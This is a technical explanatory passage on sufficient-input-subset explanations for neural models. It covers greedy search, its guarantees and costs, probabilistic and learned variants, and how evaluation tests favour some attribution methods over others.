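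Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, call such a list a sufficient input subset. Let f(x) be the score a model gives a text x, such as the probability of "positive", and let τ be a threshold that the score reaches. Write x_S for the text in which only the words in S keep their embeddings, while a mask value replaces all the others. Carter and colleagues look for sets S_1, …, S_K that have no words in common and meet three criteria:

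1. Each set is sufficient: f(x_S) ≥ τ when only the words in that set are visible.
2. Each set is minimal: no smaller set inside it also reaches τ.
3. The collection is complete: when the mask value replaces every word in every set, the remaining words score below τ.

The third criterion deals with redundancy. If "funny" and "charming" are each enough to make a review positive, a single set contains only one of them, while a complete collection contains both.

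A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so testing them all is impractical. Carter and colleagues use a greedy search, which makes the best choice available at each step and never revises it.

### The search on a five-word review

An invented classifier rates the review "Charming story, never once dull" by adding up points for its words and turning the total into a probability with the logistic function. "Charming" is worth 2 points, "story" 0.2 and "once" −0.2. "Never" alone is worth −1 and "dull" alone −2, but together they are worth +2. Masked words are worth nothing. The full review totals 4 points, which gives a probability of 0.982, and the threshold is 0.85.

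The first procedure, BackSelect, masks one word at a time. At each step it tries masking each visible word, then keeps the mask that leaves the highest score.

| Words still visible | Word masked next | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| charming, story, never, once, dull | once | 0.985 |
| charming, story, never, dull | story | 0.982 |
| charming, never, dull | charming | 0.881 |
| never, dull | dull | 0.269 |
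| never | never | 0.500 |

FindSIS then starts from the fully masked review and restores the words in reverse order. Restoring "never" gives 0.269, and adding "dull" gives 0.881. This passes the threshold, so the first set is "never" and "dull".

SIScollection repeats both procedures on the words outside the first set. "Charming", "story" and "once" together still score 0.881, and the second search returns "charming" alone. The two remaining words, "story" and "once", score only 0.5, so the search ends with two sets.

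BackSelect continues until it has masked everything, because the score can fall below the threshold and then recover. Carter and colleagues show this with an image of a handwritten 9, where stopping the first time the score fell below the threshold would have returned a much larger set of pixels.

Working backwards also helps find words that matter only in combination. Suppose a forward search had already found "charming" and then built a second set by adding the best remaining word each time. It would add "story", "once" and "never" before "dull", and return all four words.

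### Cost and guarantees

The first set took 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 trial maskings, and the second took six. Finding k sets in a text of p words takes O(p²k) model calls. One set in a 200-word review takes about 20,100 calls. Running all the trials of one step in parallel cuts the number of successive rounds to O(pk).

Carter and colleagues prove that masking any single word of a returned set takes the score below τ. This holds because BackSelect tried masking each word when only that set was visible, and the highest resulting score was below τ. They also prove that the words outside the collection together score below τ, unless the collection contains the whole text.

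The returned set may still not be the smallest. In the example, the search first returned two words, although "charming" alone would have been enough. The search can also violate the second criterion by returning a set that contains a smaller sufficient one. If "never" and "dull" together added 1.2 points instead of 2, the first set would be "charming", "never" and "dull". Masking any one of these words leaves a score of at most 0.769, but masking both "never" and "dull" leaves only "charming", which scores 0.881.

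There is probably no fast search that always finds the smallest set. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that the problem is NP-complete for networks that use max(0, x), even with a fixed mask value, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. Getting close to the smallest size is also hard in the worst case, though a greedy search may do well on ordinary texts.

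If the fully masked text already reaches τ, the method returns the empty set, the smallest possible sufficient set. This happens when a model has a default decision. For example, a spam filter might label every message "harmless" unless it finds evidence of spam, so it needs no particular word to give that label. Individual words may still affect the score, but this method can't show it.

### Sufficient words in beer reviews

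Carter and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs that read beer reviews and predicted the reviewers' ratings of aroma, appearance or palate on a scale from 0 to 1. For aroma, they looked for the words that led to predictions of at least 0.85 in reviews the network had not seen during training. Most of these reviews had only one or two sufficient sets of words.

The paper compared its sets with the top-scoring words from LIME, integrated gradients and a method that masks each word separately. When every method had to choose the same number of words, the other methods' choices often gave predictions far below the 0.85 threshold. In a second test, FindSIS added words in each method's order until the prediction reached the threshold.

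| Source of the word order | Median share of the review | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| BackSelect | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking each word separately | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

The comparison favours BackSelect because it chooses words by the same masked score that the test uses. LIME learned its scores from texts with words deleted, not masked. For integrated gradients, Carter and colleagues added up absolute values, so words that lowered the rating could also rank near the top. Masking each word separately did almost as well as BackSelect, which suggests much of the advantage over LIME and integrated gradients comes from using the same mask value in the search and the test.

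Human annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in these reviews, but those sentences were often not enough for the LSTM. In one case, the prediction fell from 0.928 to about 0.62 when the network saw only the marked text. A network can rely on words that people consider irrelevant, so an explanation that differs from the human annotations is not necessarily faulty.

DNA provides a better test because biologists already know many of the short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Carter and colleagues examined 422 networks that predict binding, and the subsets they found matched the known patterns more closely than the other methods' selections did.

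They also trained a CNN on the aroma ratings. Its average squared error on new reviews was 0.026, almost the same as the LSTM's 0.025. Yet words that were sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other. The CNN often needed only general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", while the LSTM relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma". A sufficient subset therefore describes how a particular model responds to a text, not which words determine the text's meaning.

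### What to put in place of a missing word

The result also depends on the mask value. Carter and colleagues used the average of all word embeddings. To test this choice, they replaced a random word in a random review 10,000 times, either with the average embedding or with another word drawn from the reviews. The prediction changed by −0.0007 on average in both cases, and the changes varied slightly less with the average embedding. Replacing the word with a vector of zeros, replacing it with the padding embedding, and deleting it all caused larger changes.

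This experiment supports using the average embedding to replace one word. But when the search finds a typical set, about 96 per cent of the review is copies of that vector. The LSTM was not trained on inputs like this, so its score may partly reflect how unusual the input is.

For BERT, the mask token used in pre-training is a natural mask value, but pre-training usually hides about 15 per cent of the tokens, far fewer than a search for a small set of words does.

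The problem is harder for models that predict text from left to right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. Masked-diffusion models do learn to represent missing information, because they are trained to restore hidden tokens throughout a text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in the prompts of large language models with a mask token and argues that this introduces no artificial signals. The argument is convincing only for a model that has learned what the mask token means, since any other model would process it as just another unusual token.

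### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

A small sufficient set may not make sense to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used BackSelect on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They kept the 5 per cent of each picture's pixels that BackSelect masks last and set the rest to zero. The network ResNet20 classified 92.5 per cent of these remnants correctly, the same as for full pictures. Four people classified 19.2 per cent of such remnants correctly. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a model assigns a class with high confidence based on a part of the input that has no recognisable content.

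A version of the search for larger photographs uses gradients instead of trial maskings and masks many pixels at each step. It needs far fewer model calls but may find larger sets than the original search. Inception v3, a widely used network, needed on average only 9 per cent of a photograph's pixels to reach 90 per cent confidence. For a picture of a pizza, these pixels were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table.

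One explanation is that the pixels form real statistical patterns that people don't notice. Carter and colleagues found evidence for this by training new networks on only the 5 per cent remnants. These networks classified 92 to 95 per cent of new remnants correctly, compared with 50 to 54 per cent for networks trained and tested on random pixels.

The experiment has a weakness, however, because a new network could learn to infer the class from the positions of the remaining pixels, even if their colours contained little information about it. BackSelect chooses pixels that support the first network's prediction, so their positions can reveal that prediction. The remnants also transferred badly between networks trained on full pictures. A ResNet18 classified 94.8 per cent of its own remnants correctly, but a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting values classified 25.8 per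 cent of them correctly. A small sufficient set may therefore reflect one network's quirks more than the picture's content.

Two changes to the models made the sufficient sets larger. One was averaging the outputs of several networks, so a set had to suffice for the combined output. The other was randomly hiding a fifth of the pixels during both training and use. Hiding pixels lowered ResNet20's accuracy from 92.5 to 91.0 per cent on ordinary pictures but raised it from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones.

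Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, applied the same search to models that find code, summarise it and detect duplicate bug reports. They also trained models with 15, 40 or 80 per cent of the text masked. Performance changed by no more than about 10 per cent between the 15 and 80 per cent rates, although people could no longer follow the text at 40 per cent. They concluded that pre-trained language models overinterpret too, and found that averaging several models reduces the problem. Because they trained the models on the reduced inputs, the results mainly show what a model can learn from fragments, and are weaker evidence that a model trained on complete text ignores the rest of it.

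### Sufficient with a given probability

One way to depend less on a single mask value is to try many replacements. Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, state the condition as

Pr[the model's decision on z is the same as on x, given z_S = x_S] ≥ δ.

Here z is a random input that has the same words as x in the set S, and its other words come from a chosen distribution. The required probability is δ, though some papers write this probability as 1 − δ.

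Suppose we keep only "charming" in "Charming story, never once dull" and replace each of the other four words. Each replacement has a 5 per cent chance of being "awful", worth −3 points, and is otherwise neutral. A single "awful" changes the label, so the label stays positive with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. "Charming" is therefore sufficient at δ = 0.8 but not at δ = 0.9.

The best-known method of this kind is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018. It looks for a small set of words that, when left in place, keeps the prediction the same in most of a sample of texts where other words have been replaced. The replacements can be random words or words similar to the originals.

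Logically guaranteed explanations, also called abductive explanations or prime implicants, meet a stricter condition, which is that the decision must stay the same for every permitted replacement, however unlikely. If "awful" is the worst permitted word in the example, at least four of the five words have to stay, because two free positions could subtract 6 points, more than the rest of the review can offset.

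A set with this guarantee is also sufficient for any distribution over the permitted replacements, and for any permitted mask value. But checking even one set can be difficult, because the proof must cover every permitted replacement. Researchers have therefore found such sets mostly for decision trees, linear models and small networks.

The distribution from which replacement words are drawn matters as much as the mask value did. If the replacements are realistic given the words that stay, keeping "charming" makes them more likely to include praise. The word may then pass the test partly because it predicts the rest of the review, even if the model gives it little weight. Uniformly random replacements avoid this effect but produce nonsense.

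Bassan and colleagues compared these ideas on BERT, using the IMDB reviews and sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They also trained models to mark a sufficient set as they make a prediction, adding two penalties to the usual training loss, one for a prediction that changes when only the marked words remain and one for large sets. The table gives the average share of the text in each set and how often the set kept the prediction the same.

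| Task | Method | Share of text | Same prediction with mask tokens | Same prediction with random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| IMDB | Sufficient input subsets | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| IMDB | Trained with mask tokens | 29.0% | 98.1% | – |
| IMDB | Trained with random words | 49.7% | – | 95.7% |
| SNLI | Anchors | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| SNLI | Sufficient input subsets | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
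| SNLI | Trained with mask tokens | 39.0% | 95.9% | – |
| SNLI | Trained with random words | 53.7% | – | 95.4% |

On IMDB, the tiny sets from Anchors usually passed when the other words were replaced with random words but failed when they were replaced with mask tokens, so a set that suffices under one replacement may not suffice under another. The 49.3 per cent for sufficient input subsets on SNLI is surprising, because the original search guarantees that every set passes under its own mask value. The search and the test probably used different mask values or settings.

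The trained models produced an explanation in about a thousandth of a second, compared with 15 to 95 seconds for the search methods, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Their sets passed more often but were also larger, which makes passing more likely. This approach also explains a newly trained model, not one already in use.

### Learning which words to select

A search starts again for every text. L2X, short for "learning to explain", instead trains a network once to select words. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, define its objective in terms of mutual information:

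max I(X_S;Y), with exactly k words in S.

I(X_S;Y) is the mutual information between the selected words, X_S, and the model's prediction, Y. It differs from the input-noise estimate, which measures information about the words themselves. For a classifier with two labels, I(X_S;Y) can't exceed 1 bit, however many words are selected.

Mutual information also captures the importance of words that matter only together. In one of Chen and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the label depends on the product of two numbers, and neither number alone gives any information about the label.

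The best selection leaves the least uncertainty about the model's prediction. Computing that uncertainty would require averaging the model's predictions over all texts that contain the selected words. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the prediction from the selected words. As in bottleneck attribution, reducing the cross-entropy of these estimates raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected words and the prediction.

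The training procedure has four steps:

1. A selector network reads the text and gives every word an importance score.
2. The procedure draws up to k words at random according to these scores. It uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces yes-or-no choices with weights close to 0 or 1 so that gradients can pass through them.
3. The second network receives the text with the unselected embeddings set to zero and guesses the original model's prediction.
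4. Training adjusts both networks to make the guesses more accurate.

To explain a new text, the selector picks the k words with the highest scores. This takes one pass through the selector, while LIME and the related method Kernel SHAP need thousands of calls to the original model. Chen and colleagues report that L2X worked well on synthetic data with known relevant features and on real data, in tests that included human judges.

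VIBI, which Bang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a penalty for the information in the selection T:

max I(T;Y) − β I(X;T).

This is the information bottleneck with selected words in place of a compressed hidden state. T can also consist of phrases or sentences. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes the two terms as a trade-off between sufficiency and brevity. Brevity in bits depends on how rare the words are as well as how many there are. Ignoring context, a word that occurs once in 10,000 words carries 13.3 bits, and one that occurs once in 20 carries 4.3.

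VIBI also trains a second network to imitate the original model's predictions from the selected words. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) replaced those predictions with the correct labels and obtained features that were as good or better. This is useful for finding informative words, but it raises a problem for using VIBI to explain a model, because a selector that does equally well without the original model may pick words that predict the label in general rather than the words that model uses.

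A more basic flaw affects any method that trains the selector and the second network together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes how the selector in such methods can encode the prediction in its choice of words. For example, it could keep "the" in every positive review and "a" in every negative one. The second network would learn this code and predict every label correctly. I(X_S;Y) would reach its maximum, although neither word has anything to do with sentiment. One safeguard is to give the selected words to the original model, which never learned the code.

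### Masks predicted from hidden states

Differentiable masking uses this safeguard and also uses the hidden states. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) developed it in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* to avoid what they call hindsight bias, the assumption that if removing a word leaves the prediction unchanged, the model did not use that word.

They illustrate the problem with a network that decides whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. When it does, a search for the smallest sufficient set returns a single 8, because a list with one 8 and no 1s has the same answer. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, which required counting all the 8s and 1s.

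Differentiable masking trains small classifiers to predict from the hidden states which words are unnecessary. For layer ℓ, it works as follows:

1. Run the original model and collect its hidden states up to layer ℓ.
2. At each of these layers, a classifier votes to keep or mask every word. One vote to mask is enough.
3. Replace the masked words with a vector b, which training adjusts along with the classifiers.
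4. Run the original model again on the masked text and compare its output ŷ with the original output y.

The objective is

min (number of words kept), subject to D(y‖ŷ) ≤ m,

where D is a measure of the difference between the outputs and m is the largest difference allowed. Because the number of words changes in jumps, De Cao and colleagues use random masks during training and minimise the expected number.

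In the digit task, the classifiers could not mask anything from the embeddings alone, because a digit's embedding doesn't contain the question. One layer later, each digit's vector reflected whether the question mentioned it, and the classifiers masked everything except 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues also scored this layer's hidden states. They argue that the correct scores are equal for all the 8s and 1s and zero for the other digits. On a scale from 0 to 0.69 nats, the average distance from these scores was 0.27 for an exact search and 0.00 for differentiable masking.

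On a question about where an American football team practised, the classifiers could mask the name of the hotel where the team had stayed only after 13 to 16 layers of a 24-layer BERT. This shows how many layers the model needs before its hidden states contain enough information to rule out the hotel, which a sufficient input subset can't show. But like any probe, a classifier may fail because it is too weak. Even when it succeeds, later layers may still use the words it masked.

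If the learned vector b by itself pushed the model towards "positive", the classifiers could mask most words in positive reviews without changing the output. Sufficient input subsets have the same problem when the masked text already passes the threshold.

De Cao and colleagues tested how well training approximates an exact search by fitting masks to individual sentences from SST-2's parent dataset, without using hidden states. Their form of random mask found an optimal set for 32.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 8.8 per cent for REINFORCE, an older way of training with random choices. The masks are useful approximations, but they usually miss the smallest set.

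### Sufficient sets in large language models

BackSelect would need about 2 million model calls to find one sufficient set in a 2,000-token prompt. A chatbot also produces a whole answer instead of one label, so researchers have to decide which differences between answers matter. *JoPA* (2024) addresses the second problem by scoring each mask over the prompt against the entire generated answer. It searches over all tokens jointly because removing one token at a time can miss combinations.

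A simpler search tries only the most recent words. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines the minimal context length as the smallest number ℓ for which a model given only the last ℓ tokens predicts the next token correctly and with enough confidence. The search needs at most one model call per length. It also needs no mask value, because it cuts off the earlier text instead of replacing it. But it can't skip irrelevant words in the middle, so if the decisive word is 500 tokens back, the minimal context includes all 500 tokens.

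*Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) allows the words to change by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt. The search keeps versions that are short and produce an answer similar to the original one. The tests used 60 prompts averaging 128 words. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best method cut prompts to 4 per cent of their length in characters, and the answers had a similarity of 0.89 on BERTScore, which compares texts by their contextual embeddings. For Qwen2.5 32B, the shortest prompts averaged 17 per cent of the original length, with the same similarity.

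Those figures probably overstate how much of each prompt was unnecessary. Four per cent of an average prompt is about five words, too few for most of the details in a long request. The search gave length and similarity equal weight, so it could accept a worse answer if the prompt was much shorter. BERTScore is also often high for unrelated English texts unless researchers rescale it. A rewritten prompt can express several ideas in one new word, so its length does not show which of the original words would have sufficed.

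Much recent work on learned masks selects parts of the model instead of words. Earlier methods trained a new mask for each size of selection. *Matryoshka attribution* draws a size at random at every training step, so it learns one ranking for all sizes. The selections are nested, so the best ten parts always include the best five. A single ranking is efficient, but it can miss two parts that work only together, just as a forward search through the five-word review would miss "never" and "dull".

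*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looks for the smallest set of internal components that reproduces a prediction when all the others at the same position are set to zero. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, it found sets of 2 to 21 components out of tens of thousands. Two were enough in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and random sets of the same size never reproduced the prediction. These figures cover only the searches that succeeded, so they may make the models look simpler than they are. They also don't mean that two words of the prompt are enough, because a single component can carry information that earlier layers gathered from many words.

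## Noise estimates and sufficient subsets on the same cases

The input-noise estimate and the search for sufficient subsets both remove as much of the input as they can while keeping some result of the model nearly unchanged. They differ in how they remove input and which result they preserve. Small functions that we can solve by hand show when these differences matter.

### A common form

| | Input-noise estimate | Bottleneck attribution | Sufficient input subset |
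|---|---|---|---|
| What the method changes | Word embeddings | Vectors in a hidden layer | Words of the input |
| What must stay nearly the same | Hidden state | Prediction | Decision |
| What replaces the lost information | Gaussian noise around the actual embedding | Gaussian noise with the layer's usual mean and spread | Mask value |
| Result | An amount of noise per word | An amount of information per position | One or more sets of words |

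Guan and colleagues penalise movement of the hidden state, but we can also write their problem with a limit τ on the average squared movement:

minimise Σ −log σ_i, subject to E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² ≤ τ.

The sum is large when many embeddings have to stay close to their actual values. The subset problem of Carter and colleagues has the same form:

minimise the number of words in S, subject to f(x_S) ≥ threshold.

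The two ways of counting coincide if the noise on each word can have only two sizes, σ_low for a word that stays and σ_high for a word that goes. For a text of n words, of which |S| stay,

Σ −log σ_i = |S| log(σ_high/σ_low) − n log σ_high.

The last term is the same for every choice of words, so minimising the sum means keeping as few words as possible. With σ_low = 0.01 and σ_high = 1, each kept word adds 4.6 nats. A sufficient subset is the extreme case, in which each word either keeps its exact embedding or loses it entirely.

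Even then, the two methods differ because large noise replaces a word with many different values, while masking replaces it with one. The noise estimate also counts movement of the hidden state in any direction, whereas a subset can raise the model's score by any amount and is ruled out only if it lowers the score too much.

### Four small cases

Suppose an input has two words, each represented by one number, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.9. The mask value is 0 and the threshold is 0.8. For the noise estimate, let λσ_S² = 0.0002, which corresponds to reading the hidden state with a typical error of 0.01. The hidden state is the decision score in every row except the third.

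| Decision score f | Hidden state | σ₁ | σ₂ | Sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | Same as f | 0.010 | 0.055 | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| min(x₁, x₂) | Same as f | 0.055 | 0.010 | {x₁, x₂} |
| x₁ | (x₁, x₂) | 0.010 | 0.010 | {x₁} |
| 0.85 + 0.1x₁ + 0.05x₂ | Same as f | 0.10 | 0.20 | None |

**Either word is enough.** With the maximum, x₁ alone scores 1.0 and x₂ alone scores 0.9, so each forms a sufficient subset. But if both words receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, x₂ almost never overtakes x₁, because the gap of 0.1 is about seven standard deviations of the difference between their noise terms. Noise this small therefore affects the output almost only through x₁. The fit raises σ₂ to about 0.055, where x₂ overtakes x₁ often enough to matter. That value mainly reflects the gap between the two words' scores.

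A coarser resolution makes the scores proportionally closer. At a typical reading error of 0.1, σ₁ and σ₂ are about 0.13 and 0.19. At an error of 1, they are 1.40 and 1.46, because the noise is so much larger than the gap between the two words' values that either may end up larger.

**Both words are needed.** With the minimum, masking either word lowers the score to 0, so the only sufficient subset contains both. Small noise affects the score only through x₂, because x₂ now sets the score and x₁ is 0.1 higher. At every resolution, the values of σ are the same as for the maximum, but with the two words swapped, because Gaussian noise is symmetrical and negating the inputs and output of a maximum gives a minimum. The noise scores show which word currently sets the result, but not whether the other word could replace it or is also required.

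Carter and colleagues give a general version of these two cases for their search. Suppose several functions each read their own group of words, and each reaches the threshold exactly when no word in its group is masked. The search returns each group as a separate set if the score is the maximum of these functions, and one set containing all the groups if the score is the minimum.

**The decision depends on only one word.** In the third row, the hidden state holds both words equally well, so the noise estimate gives them equal scores. The decision uses only x₁, so the subset contains only x₁. Both results are correct. Bottleneck attribution would also treat x₂ as unnecessary, because replacing it with noise doesn't affect the decision.

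**The decision is a default.** In the fourth row, the score is 0.85 even with both words masked, so the search finds no words necessary for the decision. The noise estimates still show that the score is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂.

The two methods can rank inputs in opposite orders even when the function is linear. Let f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. The noise estimate ranks x₁ first because it tolerates a third as much noise as x₂. But x₁ contributes only 0.3, while x₂ contributes 0.9 and passes the threshold by itself, so the only sufficient subset is {x₂}. For a linear score with weights β_i and a mask value of zero, Carter and colleagues' search picks the words with the largest products β_i x_i, while the noise estimate depends only on the size of β_i. A word with a large weight and an embedding close to the mask value will therefore rank as important in the noise estimate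 but irrelevant in the search.

### Sufficient subsets for a hidden state

The input-noise estimate and the sufficient input subset differ both in how they disturb words and in what has to stay the same. To separate these effects, we can search for a sufficient subset for a hidden state: a smallest set S for which

‖Φ(x_S) − s‖² ≤ τ.

Carter and colleagues' search needs only a function that scores each input, so it can run unchanged with −‖Φ(x_S) − s‖² as the score and −τ as the threshold, and its guarantees still apply.

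Suppose the hidden state may move by at most 0.2, so τ = 0.04. Either word alone is again sufficient for the maximum, and the minimum still needs both, so the disagreement with the noise estimate in these two cases comes from how each method disturbs the words. In the third case, where the hidden state is (x₁, x₂), both words are now needed, which matches the noise estimate. The earlier disagreement in that case came from protecting the decision instead of the hidden state.

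In the default case, masking both words moves the hidden state by 0.145, so the set is still empty. With a stricter limit of 0.05, the search returns {x₁}, so it finds an influence that it misses when using the decision threshold.

A sufficient subset for the hidden state can also guarantee the decision, by the same argument that Cheng and colleagues used. With κ as the Lipschitz constant of the later layers,

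f(x_S) ≥ f(x) − κ√τ.

The decision therefore stays the same whenever κ√τ is no larger than the margin by which the original score exceeds the threshold. In the third case, κ is 1, and κ√τ and the margin both equal 0.2. A subset that is enough for the decision may not be enough for the hidden state, as {x₁} shows. When the condition on κ holds, the smallest subset for the decision can't be larger than the smallest subset for the hidden state.

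The definition is more useful when s is a single vector, such as the one at BERT's classification marker or at the last position of a decoder-only Transformer. If s joins the vectors at every position, masking a word usually changes the vector at that word's own position, so the search may have to keep nearly every word. Even for a single vector, τ must be greater than zero. If the mask value is a token from the vocabulary, the injectivity theorem implies that replacing any other token with it will almost certainly change the last vector, so at τ = 0 only the full prompt would suffice.

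A sufficient subset can also omit words that an observer could recover from the hidden state. If the hidden state is (x₁, x₂) and x₂ is 0.1, masking x₂ moves the state by 0.1. With a limit of 0.2, the search can drop x₂ even though the hidden state contains its exact value.

No published study appears to have searched for these subsets in a language model. Differentiable masking comes closest, but it uses hidden states only to choose which words to mask and then checks the model's output.

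### Settings, cost and unusual inputs

Graded scores change gradually with λ, but a sufficient subset can change abruptly with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 removes {x₂} from the results for the maximum, because x₂ alone scores 0.9. The mask value can matter even more. If it were 1 instead of 0, both the maximum and the minimum would score 1 with every word masked, so the only sufficient subset for either would be the empty one.

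The noise estimate doesn't need a mask value, but it depends on the shape and centre of the noise. Bottleneck attribution depends on β and on the layer. No natural choice of these settings would make the three methods directly comparable.

As the text gets longer, the computation needed for a subset search grows much faster than for the noise estimate. Finding one set in 100 words takes 5,050 trial maskings, about as many as the 5,000 optimisation steps in Microsoft's tutorial for the noise estimate. At 1,000 words, the search takes about 500,000. The noise estimate adjusts all the σ_i together, so a longer text slows each step but doesn't require a separate run for every word, though every layer needs its own fit. Bottleneck attribution needs only 100 noisy runs.

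The noise estimate adds noise to all words at once, so its loss reflects joint effects between words. But it reports a separate σ_i for each word, and these values can't show that "never" and "dull" work together. A subset search can return the pair, but it doesn't show how strongly the result depends on each word.

All these methods also run the model on inputs unlike real text, and the inputs in a subset search differ the most because the search masks most of the words.

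*ICE* (2026), which evaluates explanations of language models, found that measured faithfulness changed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how words were removed. When the test deleted words, 18 of the 56 combinations tried on English text did worse than random scores. Replacing the words with retrieved text makes the input more natural, but the replacement may carry some of the same information as the original. A poor result can therefore be due to the replacement as much as to the explanation.

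### Why tests favour some methods

The degradation test is a deletion test. It removes the highest-scoring words, and a larger fall in the model's score is a better result. A sufficiency test keeps only those words, so a smaller fall is better. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency results over texts that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of their tokens.

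The tests can prefer different words. In the invented review "Charming story, never once dull", the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.982.

| Word | Probability without this word | Probability with only this word |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| never | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| dull | 0.731 | 0.119 |

A method that masks one word at a time will do well on a deletion test, where the top-ranked word should be "never", because without it "dull" counts against the film. A method that searches for small sufficient sets will do well on a sufficiency test, where the top-ranked word should be "charming".

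Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, show that this advantage can be mathematically guaranteed. They say an explanation solves a test if no other explanation can do better on it. Scoring each word by the effect of deleting it solves two common tests. One checks whether deleting the top word changes the decision, and the other compares the ranking of the words with the effects of deleting them one by one. Success on these tests therefore follows from the definition of the score.

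They then used beam search to optimise a test directly. The search builds a ranking one word at a time, keeping the most promising partial rankings at each step. It aims to maximise the average fall when words are deleted minus the average fall when only those words remain. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

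| Source of the ranking | Average fall when deleting top words (higher is better) | Average fall when keeping top words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

The search that kept 100 partial rankings took 4.37 seconds per sentence, and LIME took 4.75. When it kept only one, the search took 0.38 seconds and still gave a better combined result than LIME. Zhou and Shah argue that if researchers accept these tests as the measure of quality, they have little reason to use an explanation method based on some other idea.

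Such a search could exploit quirks of the test. Zhou and Shah checked for this by planting words that the model had to use. They randomised the labels of the training texts, so that the original words no longer predicted the labels, and inserted words or sentences that did. When they inserted single words, the search ranked all of them at the top, and so did LIME and deleting one word at a time.

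With longer insertions, whether the search did better than LIME depended on the design. When only one class received an inserted sentence, 92 per cent of the inserted words were among the search's top-ranked words, compared with 84 per cent for LIME. When both classes received one, the search scored 67 per cent and LIME 72 per cent. Zhou and Shah explain that removing the inserted sentence recreates a typical text of the other class only in the one-class design, and that this is close to what their search measures.

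A planted answer is a fairer test because the explanation method has no access to it. But comparing noise estimates with sufficient subsets requires two planted answers, one for the words the hidden state keeps and one for the words the decision needs. When the hidden state is (x₁, x₂) and the decision is x₁, a deletion test would count the noise estimate's score for x₂ as an error, while a test of hidden-state reconstruction would count the subset's omission of x₂ as an error.

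Unlike most methods, bottleneck attribution was evaluated with a test that does not match its definition. Its loss resembles a sufficiency test, but Jiang and colleagues evaluated it only by deletion, so its definition did not guarantee its large lead on film reviews.

### What studies of language models have compared

No published study appears to compare the input-noise estimate with sufficient input subsets on the same language model. Existing experiments compare each with methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, but they use different models and tests, so we can't combine their results into a ranking.

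In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) used pairs of sentences in which people had marked the words that mattered for a label, such as "contradiction". They turned the full input X and the marked words E into vectors and estimated I(X;E), the information the marked words carry about the input, and I(Y;E), the information they carry about the label Y.

For the first quantity, they trained a model to match each input with its own marked words among N candidates. The estimate is log N minus the model's average cross-entropy, so it can't exceed log N, which would be 6 bits with 64 candidates. They found a slight trade-off between the two quantities for explanations that ChatGPT wrote in ordinary sentences, but not for the marked words. The study shows how to measure the information in a set of words, but people chose the sets, so it doesn't test whether a model's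 own sufficient subsets match the words its hidden states keep.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) extended the subset approach to large language models in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, searching for minimal versions of prompts that contain solved examples. They removed an average of 65.3 per cent of the examples' characters while preserving the propositions in the model's output. The shortened prompts tended to keep logical identifiers and constraint statements and lose ordinary prose. This suggests that much of the wording was redundant for those outputs, but they did not measure whether the hidden states had kept it.

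*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) makes the evaluation of token scores more balanced by using two tests, on models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The "disruption" test replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, and the "recovery" test does the same to all the other tokens. The results still depend on a single mask value, zero.

Deletion and sufficiency measures can favor different methods in large models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tested a gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM, on Llama 3.1 70B. Grad-ELLM had the best average on a measure related to deletion but not on one related to sufficiency, a difference that a single overall ranking would have hidden. Methods that concentrate their scores on fewer tokens sometimes preserved the prediction better.

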